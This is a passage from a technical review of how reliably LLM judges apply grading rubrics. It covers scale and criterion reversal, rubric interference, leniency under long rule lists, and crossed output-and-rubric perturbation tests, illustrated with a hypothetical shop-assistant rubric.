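Kim and colleagues tested all seven judges on five benchmarks. Of the 35 resulting settings, the excess disagreement was positive in 34 and zero in the other. It was above 0.02, the level they treat as meaningful, in 30 settings, and in 25 of those the 95% interval was also entirely above zero. A larger model didn't necessarily do better, as Qwen3.5-122B had more excess disagreement than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

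Some criteria were more vulnerable than others. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest excess on consistency (whether the facts in the summary match the article) and their largest on coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check an output against a source. That would fit the JudgeSense results on coherence, but gpt-5.4 had its largest excess on consistency.

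The judge might also be noisier on the unfamiliar scale, which would make the usual baseline, taken from repeated runs of the standard rubric, too low. To check this, the researchers repeated the reversed rubric too, using gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval. The model agreed with itself on 90.2% of standard scores and 86.6% of reversed ones, but on only 65.0% across the two directions. Averaging the two baselines lowered the excess disagreement from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so extra noise explains little of the excess.

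As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose scoring each output in both directions, mapping the reversed score back to the original scale, and averaging the two. Compared with a single standard score, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 settings and accuracy on paired answers in 17 of 21. But the method uses two requests instead of one, and averaging two ordinary scores can also reduce noise.

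The study therefore includes a fairer comparison in which every method uses two requests. In 20 settings with open-weight judges, combining a standard score with a reversed one never clearly beat both alternatives, two standard scores and two reversed scores. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers, the combination improved Gemma's accuracy by 2.84 points over two standard scores, but by only 0.19 over two reversed ones. Most of the 2.84-point gain seems to have come from the reversed scale, with which Gemma was more accurate.

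Averaging can't make a judge follow the descriptions. If a judge ignores them and gives the same number in both directions, every reply averages 3 once the reversed score is converted back. A reply that gets two 4s averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and one that gets two 5s averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The average no longer depends on an arbitrary direction, but it doesn't measure quality either.

### How much of the change is noise

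Li and colleagues did not measure a repeat baseline, so some of their flips may be unrelated to the order or labels. They set the temperature to zero to make the scores repeatable, but earlier sections showed that this isn't always enough.

JudgeSense used two of the same models, also at temperature zero. On its five-point coherence task, Qwen3-32B changed 2.4% of its scores on identical requests. Similar noise on BiGGen Bench would explain little of the 25% to 29% of scores that changed there. But Qwen3-8B changed 27.2% of its coherence scores on identical requests, and noise at that rate would account for roughly 60% to 90% of its score changes on BiGGen Bench.

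These comparisons are rough, because the prompts and items differ, and even the way of sending the requests can matter. With the same items and wording, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.2% of its coherence scores on identical requests when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly, and 31.6% when they ran it through an agent system that sent the items in batches.

In the BiGGen Bench table, each judge's lowest flip rate is a rough upper limit on its repeat baseline, because even a prompt change with no effect would produce about as many flips as a repeat. Qwen3-8B's lowest rate was 30.5%, with letter grades, and its highest was 46.2%, with the scores listed from 5 to 1. Listing the scores in that order therefore probably raised its flip rate about 16 points or more above the repeat baseline. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 7 points. With 2,780 answers, gaps this large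 are unlikely to be due to chance.

The central finding, that a rubric's presentation changes scores, therefore holds. Li and colleagues' conclusion that more powerful judges tend to be more robust is less certain. They cite the gap between the two Qwen3 models, but Qwen3-8B may simply be noisier. JudgeSense found no consistent relationship between model size and sensitivity to wording within the Qwen3 family after subtracting the baseline.

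### Whether a reworded rubric is a new instrument

All of these tests assume that two versions of a rubric should produce the same verdict. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) accept this assumption only for small surface changes. Their tests add typos or line breaks, or replace five words with synonyms. They argue that rewriting whole sentences or reordering the rubric creates a new measuring instrument, which needs a separate check. On this view, a different score after reordering shows that the two instruments differ, but not that either is unreliable.

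The objection has some force for rewording, because wordings that look interchangeable can differ in meaning. A reply that says only "a fee applies" would meet the criterion "It mentions the fee" but arguably not "It tells the customer the fee", which could mean that the reply has to state the amount. A judge that gives different verdicts under the two wordings may have applied both correctly.

Even when two versions measure the same quality, one may be stricter. Choi and colleagues use a model from educational testing that makes this precise. The chance that an output gets a score of at least k is

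P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the output, which is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own βₖ, the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or more, and its own α, which describes how sharply it separates good outputs from bad ones. A version with higher βₖ gives lower scores, and the shop could correct for that by lowering its pass mark. If α is lower, the scores carry less information, and moving the pass mark won't restore it. The model can't settle the objection, though, because it assumes that every version measures the same quality.

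The size of a change to a rubric is a poor guide to whether it creates a new instrument. One of the study's prompts asks for separate scores for coherence and complexity, among other qualities. The synonym version of that prompt replaced "consistent" with "coherent" and "sophisticated" with "complex". Because the new words refer to other criteria in the prompt, they could well change what the judge looks for. Reordering a rubric may look like a bigger change, but it keeps every word, which a program can verify.

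*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* points out that if a judge's verdict changes between two equivalent versions, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. This gives a minimum error rate without any human labels. If a judge changes 20% of its pass-or-fail verdicts between equivalent versions, its average error rate over the two must be at least 10%. This calculation doesn't require subtracting a repeat baseline, because wrong verdicts caused by noise still count as errors.

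That argument is weaker for a five-point scale with vague descriptions, where careful people might disagree about whether to give a 3 or a 4. Clearer rubrics probably reduce the problem. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), which introduces a scoring method called RULERS, found that RULERS had a smaller stability advantage over other methods when the rubric was simple and concise.

If a team could just as easily have written either version of a rubric, and the judge's verdicts under the two differ on a fifth of the replies, the team's results depend on a choice that nobody made deliberately. Calling the new version a different instrument doesn't change that. To find out what to fix, the team can ask several people to apply both versions to the replies on which the judge changed its verdict. If the people's verdicts change too, the wording is ambiguous and the team should rewrite it.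 If their verdicts stay the same, the problem is with the judge.

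## Adding criteria to a rubric or reversing what it asks for

A tester can also change what the rubric requires and still know what the verdict should be. Suppose the shop adds a fourth criterion, "It offers an exchange as an alternative." The headphones reply should now fail overall because it offers no exchange, but it should still pass criterion 2 because it mentions the $5 fee. If the shop instead reverses criterion 2 to "It does not mention the fee for opened items", the reply should fail that criterion.

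A good judge passes both tests. A judge that ignores the rubric will probably give the same verdict on criterion 2 whatever other criteria are added, so only the reversal will reveal the problem. A judge that uses the rubric but doesn't keep the criteria separate may handle the reversal well and still change its verdict on criterion 2 when the shop adds the exchange criterion.

A tester who adds criteria to a rubric has to compare verdicts on the original criterion, since the additions can legitimately change the overall verdict. If an output must meet every criterion, each addition gives the judge another chance to fail it. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, point out that if ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good outputs will pass all ten (0.95¹⁰). They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade answers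 that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Going from three criteria to ten cut the share of faithful answers that passed from 77.5% to 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful answers caught rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%. Some of the new criteria forbade things that the human labellers had accepted, such as a small inference from two passages, so the judge may well have applied those criteria correctly when it failed answers labelled faithful.

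### Verdicts that depend on the other criteria

Grading all the criteria in one request is cheaper than sending a request for each. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that it also changes the verdicts, an effect they call rubric interference. Let J(y, r)[c] be the verdict on criterion c when the judge applies the whole of rubric r to output y. A judge free of interference would satisfy

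J(y, r)[c] = J(y, r′)[c]

for any two rubrics r and r′ that both contain c.

They propose four tests. Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion graded alone with the verdict on it within the full rubric. Subsetting compares verdicts under a small set of criteria with verdicts under a larger set that includes it. Reordering shuffles the criteria. Noise injection adds criteria from unrelated conversations. For example, the shop's rubric might gain a criterion that the reply recommends a blood test.

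The study gives no separate results for subsetting. For the other three tests, the table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed on HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per response. The last column gives the percentage of responses for which no verdict changed under expansion.

| Judge | Expansion | Reordering | Noise | No change under expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1 | 11.4 | 12.4 | 22 |
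| Qwen3-14B | 12.6 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.3 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7 | 21.7 | 24.5 | 8 |

Random variation explains little of this, because every judge gave the same verdict on at least 98% of repeated requests. In the noise column, adding criteria from other people's conversations changed at least a tenth of the verdicts, even though those criteria can't bear on whether the response meets its own. Reordering the criteria changed about as many, so a tester who adds a criterion should put it at the end of the list so that the others keep their positions.

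The last column worsens quickly as rubrics get longer, mostly because each response has more verdicts that could change. When Qwen3-32B graded two, four or eight HealthBench criteria together, the share of responses with no changed verdict fell from 79.6% to 60.0% to 35.0%, but the share of individual verdicts that changed stayed at about the same level (10.5%, 11.8% and 11.6%). If each of eight verdicts has an 88.4% chance of staying the same, all eight will do so about 37% of the time. For this judge, then, grading a criterion alongside one other changed its verdict nearly as often as grading it alongside seven others. The interference itself did grow on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with graded scores, where Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

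Interference can raise or lower scores. For example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer about business ethics that cited no source. It gave comprehension and factuality 3 out of 5 each when it graded them separately, but 4 and 2 when it graded them together. Its explanation for the factuality score also became harsher. It first wrote that the concept was accurate but unsupported, and then that the answer gave no factual evidence.

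### Judges that become lenient in a long list of rules

All four of those judges are open-weight models from 2024 or 2025. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a much longer list of 57 short rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For 500 conversations with AI assistants, each judge decided whether the assistant had broken a rule, first with that rule alone and then with all 57 in one request. The researchers repeated every request five times.

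Depending on the judge, between 37 and 45 of the 57 rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. In nearly all of these cases, the judge found fewer violations when given the whole list. The largest shifts were often on matters of style, such as "Be warm", but judges also became more lenient on rules that OpenAI treats as absolute. At least one judge became significantly stricter on four of the rules.

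In one conversation, a tired parent asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep, and wanted a plain answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The assistant replied that short-term use was generally considered safe, gave a typical dose, and added that in the parent's place it would "probably try it for a few weeks". When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", it found a violation because the reply gave specific doses and a personal recommendation about a child's medication. When given all 57 rules, including that one, it noted the same recommendation and that the reply didn't suggest asking a pediatrician. But it concluded, "I don't see major violations here," and found that the reply broke none of the rules.

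The judge identified the problem but seems to have assessed whether anything was seriously wrong, rather than whether the reply broke this rule. This may be why making the judges write a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict didn't reliably help. Compared with asking only for a verdict, it made three judges more consistent and two, including Haiku, less consistent.

Liao and colleagues also measure what they call multi-rule inconsistency. They code each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. The verdict on the whole list should equal the highest verdict on any single rule, since violating any one rule violates the list. A judge is inconsistent on a conversation when the two differ. The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

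Part of that rise would occur even if the judge were equally lenient with long and short lists, because one stray "yes" among the separate verdicts is enough to create an inconsistency. If a judge had a 1% chance of a stray "yes" on each verdict, it would give at least one in 2% of conversations with two rules and in 44% of those with 57. The rule-by-rule comparison is therefore better evidence of leniency. It shows that judges are more lenient with 57 rules than with one, but not how quickly leniency increases as rules are added.

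When a judge saw all the rules together, its overall verdict almost always followed from the verdicts it had just written for each rule. The inconsistency must therefore come from those individual verdicts, which differed from the ones the judge gave when it saw each rule alone.

These results don't show which verdict was right, because the rules are only a few words long and the study has no human verdicts for comparison. A judge given a single rule may look too hard for a violation. In another case, the assistant told a slightly drunk passenger to take over driving from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B reached two different verdicts, and either is arguable. It found a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but when given the whole list it decided that the advice encouraged safety.

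Some interaction between rules is also legitimate. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and a rule such as "No topic is off limits" might reasonably affect how a judge reads the one about regulated advice. The researchers therefore also tried the Model Spec's own ranking of which rules override others. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for the sixth. They also tried counting only two kinds of inconsistency, missed violations of the top-ranked rules and overall violations that no separate verdict supported. Every judge was still inconsistent on more than 20% of conversations. A tester who wants a clear expected verdict should add criteria unrelated to the original one, as in the noise test.

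### Grading criteria singly or together

To test whether a judge is more accurate when it grades each criterion separately, a tester needs correct verdicts to compare with the judge's. *RubricEval* has 3,486, each on whether a response meets one criterion. On a sample of these, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it graded one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it graded the whole rubric at once. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the response met and on those it didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

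The benchmark's selection of items exaggerates the advantage of grading criteria individually. Its developers had four models grade whole rubrics and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, where whole-rubric grading was already unreliable. The same four models then graded those criteria individually, and wherever they agreed, the developers treated their verdict as the correct answer. This almost guaranteed that individual grading would do better on those items. But it also did better on the harder items, where two other models decided the correct answer after reading the four models' reasons.

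Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* because people labelled everything in their benchmark, RuVerBench. It contains 1,615 verdicts on research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 843 on transcripts of coding agents averaging about 49,000. On a fifth of the benchmark, they compared grading one criterion per request with grading several together in one request.

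The effect on balanced accuracy was small and mixed for research reports, ranging from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.5, but mostly large for coding transcripts. The table shows the change in points for four of the judges.

| Criteria per request | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
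| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on all the coding items when it graded them one at a time, so a loss of 35 points would leave it close to guessing. The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain because only 145 of the 843 coding verdicts are failures. A fifth of the benchmark should contain about 29 failures, and balanced accuracy gives them as much weight as all the passes, so one more missed failure could move a judge's score by almost two points. But every judge the researchers tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

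The difference between reports and transcripts suggests that the amount of evidence matters more than the number of criteria. A judge has to follow the whole transcript to check whether an agent read each file before editing it, and five such criteria require five different searches. The shop's rubric and replies are both short, so grading all the criteria together may be good enough. The shop can find out by grading fifty replies with the criteria together and then separately, and having people decide the criteria where the verdicts differ.

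### Reversing a criterion

A judge can only pass a reversal test by reading the criterion. A reversed criterion requires the opposite of the original, whereas the reversed scale that Kim and colleagues used swaps the numbers and keeps the requirements.

The hard part is writing the reversal, because two opposite-sounding criteria can both be unmet. Compare the headphones reply with one that says only "Yes, you can":

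| Criterion | Reversed version | Headphones reply | "Yes, you can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It mentions the fee | It does not mention the fee | Pass, then fail | Fail, then pass |
| It states the correct number of days | It states a wrong number of days | Pass, then fail | Fail, then fail |

In the first row, every reply meets exactly one of the two versions, so the verdict must change. In the second row, a reply that gives no number meets neither version, so the judge should fail it under both. No reply can meet both versions in either row, so passing a reply under both is always a mistake.

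This matters for the results of Bagaria and colleagues, whose reversal experiments on HealthBench the first section introduced. In their output experiment, they took 500 conversations and one criterion from each. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and the researchers looked over the pairs. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each response separately. They obtained 493 usable pairs:

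| Response written to satisfy | Response written to violate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 37.7% |
| Fail | Pass | 17.8% |
| Pass | Pass | 21.7% |
| Fail | Fail | 22.7% |

Judging by coin toss would put about 25% of the pairs in each row. This judge passed 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, a paired discrimination of only 0.20. In more than one pair in six, it passed the response meant to violate the criterion and failed the one meant to satisfy it. In some of these pairs, Mistral may not have written what the researchers asked for. Others may be noise, since the researchers ran their models at a fairly high temperature (1.0), and they report no repeat baseline.

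For the rubric experiment, the researchers took 1,000 conversations with ordinary responses from two other small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral reversed the criterion, and the researchers checked that the new one was opposed to the old. The same judge graded the unchanged response under both criteria.

| Verdicts under the two criteria | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
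| One pass and one fail | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Two fails | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Two passes | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues treat every result outside the first row as a failure to follow the criterion. Passing a response on both the original and reversed criteria is certainly a failure if the two are opposed, but it is rare. Failing a response on both is harder to interpret. Suppose the original criterion is that the response tells the patient to see a doctor within a day, and the reversed one is that it tells the patient no visit is needed. A response that doesn't discuss visits meets neither. The researchers checked that the criteria were opposed, but that doesn't guarantee that every response meets one of them.

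Gemma's responses seem to have met few criteria. The counts behind the table imply that the judge failed them on at least 87% of the original criteria. If responses that weak often miss the subject of a criterion, many of the double fails could be correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often the judge ignored the criterion. A tester could measure that by writing reversals like the one in the first row of the shop's table, or by having people grade each response under both versions.

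The difference between 37.7% and the other two figures, 16.8% and 32.2%, also doesn't show that the judge is more sensitive to responses than to criteria. The two experiments used different samples of conversations, and the first used responses written to be clear cases, while the second used whatever the two models had produced. A direct comparison requires reversing both the output and the rubric on the same items, as a crossed design does.

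The judge and the model that wrote the reversals had only about 7 billion parameters each, so a low rate could mean that the judge had trouble understanding the new criterion or that it tended to ignore it. The Korean negations in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* caused similar trouble with understanding. A tester can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by avoiding "not" where possible, for example by writing "It leaves out the fee".

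### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues first tested whether a criterion's wording alone could predict the judge's verdict. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model pretrained on medical text, on criteria paired with the judge's verdicts, without showing it the conversations or responses. On held-out criteria, its balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.80 for verdicts on Gemma's responses to 0.88 for verdicts on responses from MedLlama, a medical model.

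Balanced accuracy is the better measure here because plain accuracy would be misleading. For Gemma's responses, the classifier was right 82.6% of the time, but always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time on the main HealthBench set. That guess would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy.

Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every reply from the shop's assistant would meet "It is written in English", and hardly any would meet "It quotes the section number of the returns policy", so anyone could predict most of those verdicts without seeing the replies. A judge with predictable verdicts might be reacting to the wording and paying little attention to the response, but it might also be applying the criteria correctly.

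HealthBench probably makes verdicts even easier to predict from a criterion's wording, because some of its criteria describe faults that rarely occur. A criterion such as "is overly verbose" is met only if the response has that fault, so most competent responses don't meet it. Long and repetitive responses were one of the main topics among the criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

The researchers recognize that differences in difficulty could explain the result, and say they ran the reversal experiments to separate the two explanations. They also argue that the classifier's success is probably not due only to peculiarities of the dataset, because the classifier was never given the responses and they found a similar pattern on another benchmark. That doesn't rule out difficulty, which the classifier can infer from the criterion alone on any benchmark. A better check would be to train the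 same classifier on human experts' verdicts on the same responses. If it predicted those equally well, the judge's predictability would not indicate a fault.

### Whether stronger judges follow the rubric

Earlier studies tested this less directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built 419 pairs of outputs. In each pair, one output follows the instruction and the other doesn't but may look better, for instance because its tone is more engaging. A judge that grades on general appeal will choose the wrong output. Even the best judges of 2023 had substantial room for improvement. GPT-4-Turbo became more cautious when Doddapaneni and colleagues (2024) added a rubric, but a judge could become more cautious without applying the rubric's criteria.

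Asgari and colleagues provide more direct evidence about recent judges, although they changed which criteria the rubric contained and didn't reverse any. They invented cloud systems for 12 companies, planted two security problems in each system, and wrote 72 reports on them. Of these, 24 were correct and 48 each had one flaw, such as a missed problem or a false alarm. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 graded the reports under several rubrics.

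The three judges passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports when using six handwritten criteria per system, but only between 0% and 4.2% of the same reports when using twelve criteria written by Opus. Nearly all the generated criteria that correct reports didn't meet required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Sonnet failed every flawed report under both rubrics. Since the pass rates for correct reports fell so sharply when the rubric changed, the judges can't have been relying on a fixed idea of a good report.

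The judges' behaviour without any criteria supports this. When the researchers asked only for an overall verdict, all three judges passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed all twelve reports that had missed a problem, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus passed 75.0%. The differences between judges mean little with so few reports. But Sonnet failed all twelve once it was given handwritten criteria that specified what to look for.

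Asgari and colleagues cite the classifier experiment as consistent with their view that the rubric sets the standard and the judge mostly applies it. Their criteria were well suited to showing this because they required specific facts that a judge could find in a short report. The criteria also matched common sense about what a security report might contain. A judge is more likely to disregard a criterion that conflicts with the standards it would apply without a rubric.

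Peng and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the better judges of coding transcripts in their comparison. The criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but the judge passed an agent that wrote in English because the user's request was in English. The judge had applied a sensible rule for an assistant instead of the criterion it was given. The criterion "It does not mention the fee" is meant to create the same kind of conflict, since a helpful shop assistant would normally mention the fee.

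## Crossing output perturbations with rubric perturbations

A judge can do well on tests that change only the output or only the rubric and still miss faults under a rubric wording that nobody tried on a faulty output. A crossed design can reveal such failures because the judge grades every chosen output version under every chosen rubric version.

Suppose the shop collects 200 good replies that mention the fee for opened items, and makes a degraded copy of each by deleting the fee. It is also choosing between two wordings of criterion 2. Wording A is "It mentions the fee for opened items." Wording B is "The customer learns from it that opened items carry a fee." Both require the same thing, so under either wording the originals should pass and the copies should fail. The judge's pass rates are:

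| | Originals | Degraded copies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Wording B | 88% | 70% | 18 points |

A tester who tries both wordings on the originals sees a difference of only 2 points. A tester who degrades the replies under wording A sees the pass rate drop by 60 points. Both results look good, but neither test includes the degraded copies under wording B, where the judge passes 70% of replies that should fail. The interaction is the difference between the two drops:

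interaction = (90 − 30) − (88 − 70) = 60 − 18 = 42 points

If the shop adopted wording B, it probably wouldn't notice the problem from its usual monitoring. Suppose 5% of its real replies leave out the fee. The overall pass rate would be 87.0% under wording A (0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30) and 87.1% under wording B (0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 70). But the judge would catch only 30% of the faulty replies under wording B, compared with 70% under wording A.

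A tester would at least get a warning from a set with more faulty replies. If half the replies left out the fee, the pass rate would rise from 60% under wording A to 79% under wording B. Crossing therefore helps most when a tester has tried new wordings only on good outputs or on ordinary outputs with few faults.

### How precise the interaction is

If the four pass rates came from four independent sets of 200 replies, the standard error of the interaction would be

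√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200] ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 points. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 31 to 53 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the result.

In fact the same 200 replies appear in all four cells, so the tester should calculate the interaction for each reply and then average. With a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the value for reply i is

Dᵢ = (original under A − copy under A) − (original under B − copy under B)

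Suppose Dᵢ is 1 for 96 replies, −1 for 12 and 0 for the other 92. The average is 84/200, or 0.42, as before. The standard deviation is about 0.60, and dividing it by √200 gives a standard error of 4.3 points. The paired calculation usually gives the smaller standard error, because a reply that passes under one wording tends to pass under the other.

Unlike a flip rate, an interaction needs no repeat baseline. If the tester ran wording A twice and treated the runs as two wordings, the expected interaction would be zero, because random changes in the two directions cancel on average. But noise widens the interval and can hide a real problem. A judge that grades at random has an expected interaction of zero, so the tester should always check the four pass rates too.

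Those rates also show whether one wording is merely stricter than another. Suppose a third wording, C, passes 50% of the originals and 4.5% of the copies. The drop is 45.5 points, so the interaction with wording A is 14.5 points. But deleting the fee divides the odds of a pass by about 21 under both wordings, from 9:1 to 3:7 under A and from 1:1 to 1:21 under C. Wording C has a separate problem, which is that it rejects half of the good replies. Under wording B, deleting the fee divides the odds by only about 3, so leniency alone doesn't explain the judge's weakness there.

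### Correct verdicts when both sides change

If a rubric perturbation preserves the rubric's meaning, the correct interaction is zero, so changing the output should have the same effect on the verdict under either version of the rubric. If the perturbation changes the rubric's requirements, the tester has to work out the correct verdict V(y′, r′) for each combination of changed output and changed rubric, because the expected verdicts from the separate tests may not determine it.

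For example, suppose one edit deletes "and your receipt" from the headphones reply and another adds the criterion "It mentions the receipt" to the rubric. Each edit is meaning-preserving alone, but together they turn a pass into a fail.

Two meaning-changing perturbations can also cancel out. If the tester deletes the fee and reverses criterion 2 to "It leaves out the fee", the reply should pass that criterion again. A judge that ignored both changes would also pass the reply, because it would repeat its original verdict. The next table shows how five imaginary judges would do. P means pass, F means fail, and the interaction again counts a pass as 1.

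| What the judge does | Original | Output reversed | Criterion reversed | Both reversed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the reply with the criterion | P | F | F | P | 2 |
| Ignores both changes | P | P | P | P | 0 |
| Ignores the change of criterion | P | F | P | F | 0 |
| Ignores the change of reply | P | P | F | F | 0 |
| Applies the criterion but also insists on the fee | P | F | F | F | 1 |

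The correct interaction here is 2, the largest possible value, but it is zero for a mere rewording, so a tester must decide which value to expect before running the test.

The judge that ignores both changes gets the double reversal right and both single reversals wrong. This is a practical risk, because the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually failed to reverse its verdict when they reversed only the response or only the criterion. A test with only double reversals might have made such a judge look good.

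The last judge in the table gets both single reversals right, but it fails the reply without the fee even when the rubric asks for the fee to be left out, presumably because a helpful assistant would mention it. Only the double reversal reveals that this judge applies a requirement that isn't in the rubric, so testers need to include that test as well as the single reversals. A simple way to combine the tests is to give a judge credit for an item only if it gets all four verdicts right. A coin-tossing judge would earn credit on one item in 16, and three of the imaginary judges above, which each get half the verdicts right, would never earn any.

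### Faults crossed with criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They took 1,000 good texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, and made 18 altered versions of each, each aimed at one quality, such as grammar or agreement with the source. They also wrote or collected 80 descriptions of 11 qualities, so each quality had several wordings. Pairing all 19,000 texts, original and altered, with the 80 descriptions gives 1.52 million combinations.

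The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell after four of the alterations. Bold figures are for the quality each alteration was meant to damage.

| Alteration | Grammaticality | Simplicity | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Needlessly complex sentences | 0.56 | **0.58** | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.06 | **0.15** | 0.14 |
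| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.91 | **3.68** |

If GPT-3.5 had judged each quality separately, the bold figures would be large and the others close to zero. But conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although a false sentence can be grammatical. They lowered the non-contradiction score by 3.68 points, so changing the criterion to grammaticality reduced their effect by only 0.90 points, when it should have removed nearly all of it.

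The scores under non-matching criteria show that the judge was partly reacting to bad text in general, whichever quality it was supposed to grade. A tester who tried each fault only under its matching criterion would have missed this, because the drops there, 3.65 for spelling mistakes and 3.68 for conflicting facts, look like excellent detection.

GPT-4 Turbo, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the texts, responded better to the intended faults but was even worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Prometheus, an open model trained to grade, did worst at both. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The judges also reacted strongly to grammatical errors and contradictions when the researchers left the criterion blank, which suggests that they react this way by default.

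These judges date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Recent judges can be very sensitive to a rubric's content, as the Claude 5.5 models were in the security-report experiment by Asgari and colleagues. But criteria can still interfere with one another in newer models, so the experiment on the 2023 judges is worth repeating with them.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that large wording interactions are common. For each quality, the researchers wrote five descriptions, ranging from a bare statement such as "It measures whether the target is fluent" to a definition that explained every score. GPT-3.5 responded to the 18 alterations in almost the same way under all five. If this held for current judges, a result like the 42 points in the shop example would be rare.

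Two details weaken that inference. All five descriptions began with the name of the quality, and the researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 relied mainly on the name, so replacing it might have had more effect. The researchers also compared the descriptions by correlation, which can be high even if one wording produces smaller drops than another. The more exhaustive descriptions did make the drops somewhat larger where a drop was correct.

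### Faults crossed with different rubric content

Several newer studies grade good and faulty outputs under rubrics with different requirements. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 introduce exactly one clinical error into a copy of each good answer to a medical question, such as a missing warning or a change in how urgently the patient should seek care. GPT-4.1 then graded both versions under rubrics from several sources. The share of pairs in which the original beat the faulty copy was 7.8 percentage points higher with rubrics built from retrieved medical evidence than with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote directly from the question.

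Since the pairs were the same, that difference measures how much detection depended on the rubric. The average gap between the two versions' scores also grew, from about 5.0 to 8.7 points, but this is harder to interpret because each rubric assigns its own points to its criteria. A longer rubric or one with heavier weights can widen the gap without helping the judge catch more errors.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared four levels of rubric detail on HealthBench questions: no rubric, five general qualities, 37 criteria shared among similar questions, and criteria written for each question. The judges, all Qwen models, most often preferred a doctor's answer to a bad one when they had the question-specific criteria. Under the coarser rubrics, they often decided that both answers met the criteria, which produced ties. A model wrote the bad answers to satisfy rubrics from unrelated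 questions, so unlike controlled edits, they could differ from the good answers in many ways.

These results support testing each fault under every rubric a team might use. They don't show that the judges were unstable, because judges should catch more faults when the rubric is more specific. Testing whether detection depends on phrasing requires rubrics that state the same requirements in different words.

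### Harmless changes crossed with rubric versions

Two studies from late 2026 cross rubric versions with changes that should not affect the verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had five judges choose between two answers, in the original and swapped order, under three rubrics. Under the standard rubric, judges were to choose the better or correct response. The strict rubric added that a response with any material error should lose, and the third required judges to check the evidence before choosing. Each judge graded 619 pairs of answers from two benchmarks under all six combinations of order and rubric.

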